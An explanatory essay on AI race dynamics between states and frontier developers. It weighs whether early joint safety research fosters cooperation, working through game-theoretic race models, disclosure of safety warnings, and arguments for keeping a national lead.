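# Early cooperation on AI safety research and the danger of arms races between states and developers

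## The argument, its steps and the terms it uses

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems reliable and controllable, testing them for dangerous abilities, and checking what others have built. Competing companies in rival countries do much of it. An argument dating back to at least 2013 holds that rival states and developers are more likely to cooperate when the stakes rise if they start studying the dangers of advanced AI together early on. It also holds that a race becomes more likely if each studies the dangers alone and keeps the results to itself. A developer here is a company or laboratory that builds frontier AI models, the most capable of their day. A race is a contest to reach a capability first, in which going faster can mean taking less care.

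The argument consists of five claims, and it is possible to believe some of them and doubt others.

### The five steps

Joint research gives rivals a *shared picture* of the danger. When two teams test a model together and see it misbehave, they have the same evidence, and each knows the other has seen it. Teams that work separately can reach different conclusions in good faith, and the more worried team then has to take into account a rival that sees no danger.

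Caution takes money and time, and laboratories can reduce both by sharing methods (*cheaper caution*). If one laboratory works out how to test a model for a dangerous ability in a day instead of a month, and others can use the method, they all give up less by testing. They might also use the savings to develop AI faster, a possibility that researchers take seriously in formal models of races.

Joint projects also leave behind *working ties*: contacts on the other side, a habit of exchanging results, and sometimes verification tools, which let one party check that another is keeping an agreement.

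All of this should be easier before positions harden (the *early timing* step), because nobody yet knows who will be ahead, and budgets, careers and military plans do not yet depend on winning. But people who study a problem long before it arrives know less about what would help. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* calls this "nearsightedness", a term from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord weighs it against the chance to steer a field while it is still young.

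The remaining step, *secrecy*, is what happens when rivals do none of this. A team that cannot see its rival's work assumes that the rival is close behind and careless. It also starts to guard its own knowledge, including what it knows about safety, as an advantage. This step has the weakest theoretical support. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* mentions a model in which teams are safer when they have no information about one another, but adds that awareness of this result could encourage a culture of secrecy and hinder trust.

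### Where the argument came from

Brian Tomasik, who writes mainly about reducing suffering, put several of the pieces together in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), an essay he revised in 2016. He thought it reasonably likely that governments would end up controlling AI development, and that a race between them would reward whoever was willing to skimp on safety. His case for early timing is quite specific. Governments that think about the problem decades ahead can see that talks have time to work before anyone loses much ground, so they are less likely to panic and arm. It helped, he added, that most AI research at the time seemed to be public, so a country gave up little by waiting. (He also worried that talk of a race might start one.)

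The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed collaboration in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of those pages, he expected collaboration to bring more safety, slower progress, less damage from the conflict itself, fairer outcomes and more sharing of ideas for safety. He too wanted it to start early, because parties have less to bargain over when they cannot tell which of them will gain most. But he recognized that this is difficult because hardly anyone thinks the project important at that stage.

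Tomasik objected that teams that do not share insights about controlling AI also do not share insights about making it more capable. Working separately therefore slows everyone down as well as making them less safe, and he could not tell which effect was larger. This is a good objection, and it applies to any joint research that produces more than safety. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in the same reading-group post, was not sure that safety and capability can be separated as neatly as Bostrom's model assumes. If useful AI has to work closely with people over long periods, safer systems may simply be better products, and competition would then provide some of the safety benefits of cooperation.

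By 2017 the idea had become a principle that people could sign. One of the Asilomar AI Principles, a list drawn from a conference of AI researchers, calls for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency among those who build AI. In *Research Culture Principle*, Conn (2017) defended it partly because even competitors save money and time when they solve a common problem once.

The most careful version of the argument, in Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), is about companies. It treats safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all took care, but each has a reason not to. It names five factors that make cooperation more likely. A shorter companion piece, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), illustrates these factors, mostly with examples from other industries.

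| Factor | What it means | An illustration from OpenAI | Nearest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each party is more confident that the other will take care | Joint work on safety benchmarks | Working ties; secrecy |
| Shared upside | Care on both sides is worth more | Meetings where firms compare ways to fight fraud | Shared picture |
| Low exposure | Being the only careful party costs less | EU rules on lead-free solder: a firm that ignores them cannot sell there, so it cannot hurt those that comply | Cheaper caution |
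| Low advantage | Being the only careless party gains less | USB connectors: a maker that departs from the standard has a plug that fits nothing | Cheaper caution |
| Shared downside | Carelessness on both sides is worse | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up their own inspectorate | Shared picture |

Askell and colleagues make some of the matches in the last column themselves. They argue that joint research produces technical solutions, which lower both exposure and advantage, and that it lets each party know who is working on what, which raises trust. None of their factors is specifically about early timing, but they remark that parties who expect to deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to cooperate early, to build trust and avoid retaliation. Very fast AI progress would weaken that reason, because the parties would have fewer future dealings.

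### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Behind the five factors stands a simple game. Two parties each choose whether to take care or to rush. Let *p* be the chance that one party gives to the other's taking care. Let *a* be its payoff if both take care, *b* if it alone takes care, *c* if it alone rushes, and *d* if both rush. Taking care is then the better bet when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

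The outcome depends on how the four payoffs compare. The two tables below use illustrative numbers, with A's payoff first in each cell. They differ only in the payoff to a party that rushes while the other takes care.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A rushes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Stag hunt:

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
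| A rushes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by rushing, whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 4 if B takes care, and 1 instead of 0 if B rushes. B is in the same position, so both rush and get 1, though both could have had 4. That outcome is the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit apart. In this game, cooperating is best for each party if the other cooperates too, and there are two equilibria, one in which both take care and one in which both rush.

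This difference matters a great deal for the argument about joint research. With the stag hunt's numbers, A should take care if it thinks B is at least slightly more likely than not to do the same (*p* above one half). That threshold falls to one third if joint research convinces both that rushing together is worth 0.5 rather than 1, or if better methods raise the payoff of lone caution from 0 to 0.5. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, A should rush even if it is certain that B will take care, so friendly contacts and openness achieve nothing by themselves. Only a change in the payoffs can help. Askell and colleagues note that repetition can make such a change, because a party that cheats in one round can expect punishment in a later one.

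Analysts disagree about which game best describes the AI race. Several start from the prisoner's dilemma, including Abraham, Kavner and Moon in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a single round between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) instead call the contest to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They argue from the racers' own premises that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race risks both war between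 great powers and loss of control over the AI.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, shows where the line between the two games falls. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses as much. If the builder loses control, both suffer a disaster, D. When both build, each has an even chance of being first. Write *q* for the chance that the winner loses control. A side that builds alone can then expect (1 − q) × W + q × D. While that sum is positive, building is tempting even against a rival that holds back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Once it turns negative, the game is a stag hunt. The switch comes at

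q = W / (W + |D|).

The switch comes at a 50% chance of losing control if disaster is as bad as winning is good, at 10% if it is nine times as bad, and at 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

The essay is a reply to people who think an agreement hopeless. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called a safety treaty fanciful because either side could break out of it and a lag of months might be permanent. It also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without ever firing them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so the side that held back has no means of retaliating. The essay answers that the fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because the loser's payoff does not appear in the formula. That is correct, but it does not resolve Ash's worry. With W = 10, D = −90 and q = 20%, the condition for taking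 care requires each side to put the chance that the other will hold back above 44%. If each side thinks losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the game is still a stag hunt, but the required figure rises to about 62%.

Trust therefore matters a great deal even on the hopeful reading, and the essay says the hard part is verification and assurance. It also matters whether the two sides agree about *q*. If Washington puts the chance of losing control at 20% and Beijing puts it at 2%, then with the same W and D, Beijing would build regardless of what Washington did. This is the best reason to want a shared view of the risk, but joint research could also strengthen the temptation to race if it pushed *q* below the switching point, either by reassuring both governments or by really making AI safer. Nobody has measured W or D. One reader of the essay pointed out that an ageing leader might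 see fast progress as the difference between dying and living more or less forever, which would make W very large.

### Cooperation, races and arms races

In these games, cooperating just means taking care, and companies can do that while competing hard for customers. Diplomacy needs more precise terms. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses *coordination* for parties that agree on aims and pursue them separately, *collaboration* for joint work on a shared aim, and *cooperation* for both. Ministers from 27 nations and the EU coordinated when they signed a statement of intent on AI in Seoul, while the British and American AI safety institutes collaborated by testing a model together. In these terms, the argument is mostly that collaboration on research makes later coordination on restraint more likely.

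Askell and colleagues define a technology race as a competition to develop a technology, with the largest reward going to whoever comes first. Such a race need not have an end point, since companies may compete simply to stay ahead. In an arms race, states build up military power in response to each other. Unlike states, companies are subject to a higher authority, their governments. Drug makers, for example, want to be first to market, but regulation and liability keep most of them from racing to the bottom on safety.

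People can also race when the prize does not justify it. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that the fact that everyone is going fast on AI does not show that going fast is good for them, even from a selfish point of view. *The Hopium Wars* calls the rush to AGI a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, on the ground that the winner of an arms race at least ends up better off than the loser.

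At the end of 2026 both kinds of race are under way. The main contestants among states are the United States and China, which Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also singled out. Among developers, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* names Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, each of which can point to the others as a reason not to stop. Tomasik thought a contest between governments could easily be preferable to one among a dozen private developers, because a dozen parties might never agree. Even an agreement among the American companies would leave out the Chinese ones, and the American and Chinese governments have so far cooperated much less on AI than their researchers have.

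## Race models: what rivals know about each other

The idea that AI teams might be safer if they know nothing about each other goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). It conflicts with the claim that rivals race harder when they cannot see each other's work. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and several later models of AI races build on it or correct it.

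### Lead and enmity

Each team in the model has a capability, which is how quickly it could build AI if it ignored safety. It chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which slows it down. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team suffers the same disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus *enmity*, so at enmity 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

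Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader picks safety *s*. The laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* minus the lead, and that number is then its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − enmity) × s. So it leaves the leader alone as long as

(1 − enmity) × s ≥ s − lead,

which comes down to s ≤ lead / enmity. The leader has no reason to take less care than this, since it wins anyway. Safety cannot exceed 1, so

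leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and lead / enmity.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.25 without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.5, the laggard could overtake by choosing a safety level just under 0.3. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.3, compared with 0.1 from conceding.

| Enmity | Lead | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
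|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 25% |

Tripling the lead cuts the risk from 75% to 25%, and halving enmity at the original lead cuts it to 50%. Cooperation therefore lowers the risk if it makes rivals less hostile, but sharing that helps the laggard catch up raises it. Until the leader reaches full safety, the risk depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity, so a joint programme that halved both a lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.8 would leave the risk unchanged.

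Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects, or agreeing on common aims. Their model holds each team's capability fixed, so they do not work out how sharing discoveries would affect the lead. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom made a distinction that roughly matches this arithmetic. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was probably good, but worried that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race so close that no team could win while using a safety method that took any extra time.

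The source of the enmity also matters, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) names two. States may already be rivals. The United States, for example, would presumably not have run the same risks to beat Britain to the atomic bomb as it ran to beat Germany. Or the technology may be so powerful that losing is dangerous in itself, which is not true of the next fighter jet, for instance. Joint research could plausibly make two governments less hostile, but it does not reduce the advantage the technology would give the winner.

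A deal about the winnings might reduce enmity between developers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by the winner to give part of its profits to good causes. If both developers pledge half, and value the causes as highly as their own gains, enmity in effect halves, from 0.8 to 0.4 in the example. If they regard money going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls only to 0.5, and with a lead of 0.2 the risk is then 60%. The weakness is that the winner has to keep its word, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with that much power might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

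### When ignorance is safer

All these figures assume that both teams know exactly where they stand. Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even that. Capabilities are random draws between 0 and a ceiling, *µ*. With a high ceiling, skill usually decides the race, while a low one means that a team can gain a lot by cutting corners. The paper's formulas give these risks for two teams at enmity 0.8:

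| Ceiling µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 4 | 0% | 7% | 19% |

Total ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would help. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Total ignorance is a poor description of developers who publish benchmark scores with each new model.

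The last two columns show how secrecy affects the danger. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak, so the winner is a gambler only if both teams are weak, which becomes rare as the ceiling rises. When each team knows both capabilities, the leader gambles whenever the other is close behind, which happens more often. Openness is therefore more dangerous in the lower two rows but slightly safer in the top row. Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other, which is a stronger claim than their formulas support.

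(Their advice to merge projects holds up better. With everyone's capabilities in the open and a ceiling of 2, having five teams instead of two raises the risk from 35% to 60%.)

The model also assumes that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption. In their version, a state whose performance (capability minus safety) is ahead of its rival's by *d* wins with probability

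1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where *m* is *decisiveness*, a measure of how surely a small lead in performance wins the race. A performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the original model comes back.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners brings a larger advantage in them. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that as races become less decisive, the danger falls faster when capabilities are open than when they are secret. Two close rivals who know each other's capabilities are in the worst possible position when a tiny margin settles the race, but they quickly become more careful as luck plays a larger part. Rivals who don't know each other's capabilities adjust more slowly, since states that know they are weak keep taking risks. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, the two risks are equal when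 *m* is 6, where a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Open capabilities are safer below that value, and secret ones are safer above it. The surprising finding of 2013 therefore holds only for races in which a small lead nearly decides the winner.

This lends some support to the early timing step. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while nobody knows what will work, and high near the finish or when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Openness about capabilities should then be safest early in a race and could do harm later. Frontier AI in 2026 advances largely by improving on the previous model, so by this criterion the race is probably already decisive.

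The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give are less rigorous than their mathematics. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up the contest. The US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the buildup might not have happened if the Soviet leaders had backed up their claims, but they could hardly have done so with four missiles. Honest disclosure might have helped by showing the Americans that they were comfortably ahead. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, better illustrates the opposite danger, that revealing a capability in a close race can speed up a rival. The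 United States had been in no great hurry, but after Sputnik it put up a satellite within four months.

Knowing whether a rival has slowed down is also useful, and the case for openness is stronger here than for information about what a rival can do. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that push a dangerous technology forward until they stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If each finds out slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. But faster detection does not always help, because a firm that only half trusts its rival may want to see the rival stop first, and it loses less by waiting when it can detect the stop quickly. When trust is low enough, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. A companion paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh,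 2026), finds that hidden internal capabilities, such as those of unreleased models, make it harder to sustain pacing, which means holding AI capabilities to the speed at which safety work advances.

### When the loser's carelessness counts too

In the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster. Real laggards run dangerous tests too, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also try a version in which

overall safety = w × winner's safety + (1 − w) × loser's safety,

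with the weight *w* somewhere between 0.5 and 1. Each state still pays the full price of its own caution in lost speed, but now it gets only part of the benefit. Each therefore takes less care and relies on the other's, which economists call free riding.

The effect is easiest to calculate when neither state knows any capability. Safety is then multiplied by w + (1 − w) × (1 − enmity). The second term reflects what a losing state still gains from its own caution, to the extent that it values the rival's safe victory. At enmity 0.8 and equal weights, the factor is 0.6. In the top left cell of the table above, it would reduce safety from 0.625 to 0.375 and raise the risk from 37.5% to 62.5%. At enmity 0.2 the factor is 0.9, so free riding reduces safety much more between enemies than between near-friends. Emery-Xu and colleagues see the same pattern in pollution. States have cut sulphur emissions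 far more than nitrogen oxides since 1985, which the paper attributes to a state keeping more of the benefit of its own sulphur cuts.

This is probably the more realistic version for AI, because a badly controlled model in the second-best laboratory can also do harm. The leader therefore has a selfish reason to care about how its rival handles safety.

In another variation of the model, states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. If states on average consider a disaster worse, they take at least as much care, whatever they know about each other's capabilities. But a state that dreads a disaster will still cut its own safety when it faces a rival that does not. Emery-Xu and colleagues were thinking of democracies and autocracies, but the same reasoning applies to two governments that have read different evidence. The shared picture step therefore achieves less if it convinces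 only one of them than if it convinces both.

### Warnings that give away progress

Rivals also choose what to disclose, and disclosing a safety finding can reveal their capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and the company started a project to help defenders patch them. Anyone who read the warning also learned that Anthropic had a model good enough to find such vulnerabilities. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to introduce a model of the problem.

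A laboratory in Ding's model has verified evidence of a danger. It knows how advanced its own research is, but its rival does not. If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders act and an accident becomes less likely. The rival learns that rushing is riskier than it thought, but also that the laboratory is probably further along than it thought, so it has more to gain from catching up. An advanced laboratory loses the most if the rival speeds up, so it keeps quiet more often than a less advanced one with the same evidence. The rival accounts for this, so a warning raises its estimate of the laboratory's progress somewhat less than it otherwise would.

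Subsidies for reporting make this worse beyond a certain point. The table follows Ding's numerical example, in which subsidies are in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Advanced laboratories that report a danger they have found | Rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 3% | 11% | −0.020 |
| Subsidy of 1.725 | 11% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
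| Subsidy of 3.25 | 18% | 61% | −0.024 |
| Subsidy of 6.25 | 33% | 100% | +0.077 |
| Subsidy of 3.25 and a confidential channel | 31% | 8% | −0.159 |

Larger subsidies bring out more warnings, and rivals respond to each warning more often. Beyond the second row, the extra racing does more harm than the extra warnings do good, and in the fourth row the warnings do net harm. A regulator who looked only at published warnings might easily miss this, because the share of advanced laboratories among those issuing warnings stays at 60% for all but the largest subsidy.

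Without subsidies, voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident on average, provided that the laboratory's only reason for speaking is to prevent one, because it would not otherwise accept being chased by its rivals. Publicity, like a subsidy, weakens this guarantee by giving the laboratory another reason to speak. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's announcement "fear-based marketing". If that were right, outsiders could infer less from the warning about whether it made anyone safer.

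The confidential channel reaches defenders but not the rival. In the example, it reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, yet it makes the reduction in risk more than six times as large. If the rival chased public warnings as often as before, advanced laboratories would all switch to the confidential channel. The rival chases less often because it would otherwise be left chasing laboratories that are not worth catching.

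This is a problem for the argument that rivals should study dangers together, because the confidential channel works by excluding the rival. Perhaps a trusted intermediary could tell rivals about the danger without revealing whose AI system showed it, but describing that arrangement would require a different race model from Ding's.

It is unknown how often real warnings lead rivals to try to catch up. Ding concedes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The best available example is OpenAI's report that it began an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI was responding to news of progress, not to a safety warning. The effect also depends on the rival having a chance of catching up. If the sender were too far ahead,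 evidence of its progress would discourage the rival from trying.

### The case for keeping a lead

If a leader's safety depends on its lead, it has reason to protect that lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that with a two-month lead over China, the United States would have no margin for safety and would race through the most dangerous period. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of the lead, for example by waiting six months at a critical moment or by giving a large share of its computing power to safety research. He therefore wants American laboratories to guard their secrets closely. He would have the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win, promising noninterference and a share of the benefits in exchange for nonproliferation and safety norms.

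Of the arguments about AI races, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues most directly supports the one that sharing research can raise risk by narrowing the lead. At enmity 0.8, sharing that reduced a lead from 0.6 to 0.2 would triple the risk, and enmity would have to fall by two-thirds to offset this. Anyone who favours joint research has to explain why it would not narrow the lead that much, or why it would improve relations enough to compensate.

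But the formula does not support all of Aschenbrenner's position. It gives the same risk whichever country leads, so a Chinese lead of 0.6 is as safe as an American one (he has other reasons for preferring an American victory). Once the lead exceeds the enmity, a larger lead adds no safety. In the model, the leader also uses its whole lead for safety and barely wins. A government seems unlikely to do this after insisting for years that national survival depended on the race.

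The side that is behind poses the larger danger. In the basic model, it can only cut its own safety, and it gives up when that stops being worthwhile. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, though real officials may be closer to that than the model allows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, and that racing would also promote secrecy and make joint safety research much harder. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in the race model of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe a wide gap between rivals is more dangerous than a narrow one when enmity is high.

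Aschenbrenner concedes part of this. He expects a strong incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy's advantage becomes irreversible, and he hopes that his deal would prevent last-ditch sabotage. But he would make the offer when China knows that it cannot win, and China would then have the least to lose by attacking.

The strategy can also change enmity. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps create the dangerous world it describes. If a campaign to stay ahead raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. Nobody knows whether the real numbers are anything like these, but anyone who wants to defend the lead has to count both effects.

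### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness, and we cannot tell whether Aschenbrenner's two years correspond to a lead of 0.2 or 2. The models show whether a change in conditions raises or lowers the risk, but their percentages are only illustrative.

In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, every team knows exactly how much risk it takes at each level of safety, and knows that its rival knows this too. This is the more serious gap for the argument about secrecy, because the worry about separate learning is largely that teams will reach different conclusions about the danger, or think a rival is closer to winning and more reckless than it is. The missile race suggests that such mistakes can be large. The formal results on secrecy concern hidden capabilities, so they neither confirm nor refute the worry about mistaken beliefs.

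These basic models also have only one round. Teams cannot make agreements, punish cheating, spy, or stay out of the race, and Emery-Xu and colleagues list most of these options as future work. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Another limitation of the original model is its assumption that a disaster is never worse than losing to the bitterest enemy, which is odd if the disaster is human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets the harm from a disaster separately and lets it exceed the value of winning safely, so a state may prefer to forgo a risky win.

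Finally, in the basic model, each added unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit, however much anyone has learned about making AI safe. The model therefore cannot represent a safety test that slows development less, or a better method of control.

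## Race models: what happens when safety methods improve or are shared

The *cheaper caution* step assumes that laboratories would use better safety methods mainly to take more care, but they could also use them to go faster. Newer race models allow safety methods to improve, and their results differ considerably on how much of the improvement racers would use to go faster.

### When safety research keeps up

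In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each choose a speed of development, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the level of AI that people know how to handle, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. The firms face no danger while both stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, both risk a disaster that strikes at rate *λ*, called the hazard, and would end their profits for good. Firms that pace stay on the threshold, so they advance at speed *g*.

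Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. Two firms that advance together therefore gain α − β per unit. Suppose they start level on the threshold, discount the future at rate *r*, and face the same hazard anywhere above the threshold. For each dollar of current annual profit,

value of pacing forever = 1 / (r − g × (α − β))

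value of racing forever = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Racing makes profits grow faster, but the hazard works like a higher discount rate, because any year might be the last. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β).

If α − β is 0.10 a year, the hazard must be at least 5% a year when *g* is 0.5, but only 2% when *g* is 0.8. The firms give up less growth by staying on the threshold when safety progress is faster.

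That inequality only compares payoffs, but it is also the condition for pacing to be an equilibrium. A firm that breaks away can secure at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, so pacing cannot last if racing is worth more. The racing equilibrium has a different condition, λ ≤ (1 − g) × α. It does not include *β*, because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own progress while its rival's progress continues to hurt it.

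The model therefore has three regions. At a low hazard, the firms race and cannot sustain permanent pacing. At a high hazard, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are possible. The table uses illustrative values of 0.25 for *α*, 0.15 for *β* and 15% a year for the discount rate.

| Safety speed *g* | Pacing is an equilibrium at a hazard of | Racing is an equilibrium at a hazard of | Longest lag that pacing survives at a hazard of 6% |
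|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% or more | 12.5% or less | 1.4 years |
| 0.7 | 3% or more | 7.5% or less | 12 years |
| 0.8 | 2% or more | 5% or less | Any |

The last column comes from a version in which each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model. A firm that cheats can build up a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before anyone notices, and it keeps that lead even if the other firm then starts racing. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive. Faster safety progress makes it less so, since the cheat pulls ahead more slowly. (The years in the column depend entirely on the illustrative values.)

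The middle region works like the stag hunt, so better safety methods make restraint possible there but do not produce it on their own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival always races gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit if it paces until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it keeps racing, so it keeps racing even though the gain is small.

Faster safety progress can remove the racing equilibrium if the hazard is constant, as the bottom row shows for a hazard of 6%. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard instead grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* comes to 1. As *g* rises, racing firms drift away from the threshold more slowly, so racing becomes both less profitable and less dangerous.

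Whether firms race also depends on where they start. Firms that would pace themselves if they started at the threshold may race forever if safety has already fallen far behind, because they would give up too much growth and remain exposed while waiting for it to catch up. This is a fairly strong argument for acting early, and it does not depend on anyone's goodwill.

Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety progress as given, so nobody in their model pays for safety research or decides whether to share it. Under their condition, the kind of improvement also matters. A way of checking in advance what a stronger model will do raises the threshold, while a better way of limiting the damage when a model misbehaves lowers the hazard. With *g* at 0.5, cutting the hazard from 8% to 4% puts it below the 5% needed for pacing. Two firms that were running no risk may then start to race, with a hazard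 of 4% a year.

### Risk compensation

Economists call this risk compensation, meaning that people act more boldly because something has become safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that it can cancel out the benefit of a safety improvement or even raise the overall risk.

In their model, two states compete to deploy a military technology, and one of them, the leader, understands it better. In each period a state can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, or wait and perhaps learn more. The leader can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk. A disaster reduces each side's utility by 1. Losing to the rival reduces a state's utility by the level of enmity between the two, which is less than 1.

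The table gives the chance that the race ends in disaster when one state is ahead, under the paper's parameters. Each deployment of the weaker version by a state carries a 5% risk. Where the model has several equilibria, the figures are for the safest one.

| Risk each time a state deploys its strongest version | Total risk at enmity 0.3 | Total risk at enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4% | 8% |
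| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

At enmity 0.3, an improvement that cuts the risk of the strongest version from 25% to 16% raises the total risk from 4% to 17%. When the risk is 25%, both states hold back while one is ahead, and if the one behind catches up, they use only the weaker version. When it is 16%, both deploy the strongest version they have at every stage. They can't act more boldly than that, so once the risk per deployment is below about 17%, any further improvement lowers the total risk. In this example, though, even the bottom row has a higher total risk than the top row.

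The turning point comes much sooner between bitter enemies. At enmity 0.6, both states already deploy their strongest version when it carries a 25% risk, so the same improvement cuts the total risk from 27% to 17%. An early, modest safety finding is therefore more likely to help rivals who hate each other than rivals who are merely wary. Lower enmity still never raises the total risk in the model. In the 25% row it reduces the risk from 27% to 4%, a bigger drop than the enemies get from safer technology. If joint research improved relations between rivals, that could matter more than the methods it produced.

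Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back safety results until the results are good enough to reduce the danger substantially. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which the major military powers have held back from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial advance in safety might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough to field. Alternatively, researchers could work on the safety of a less powerful version, so that states have a reason to choose it over the dangerous one.

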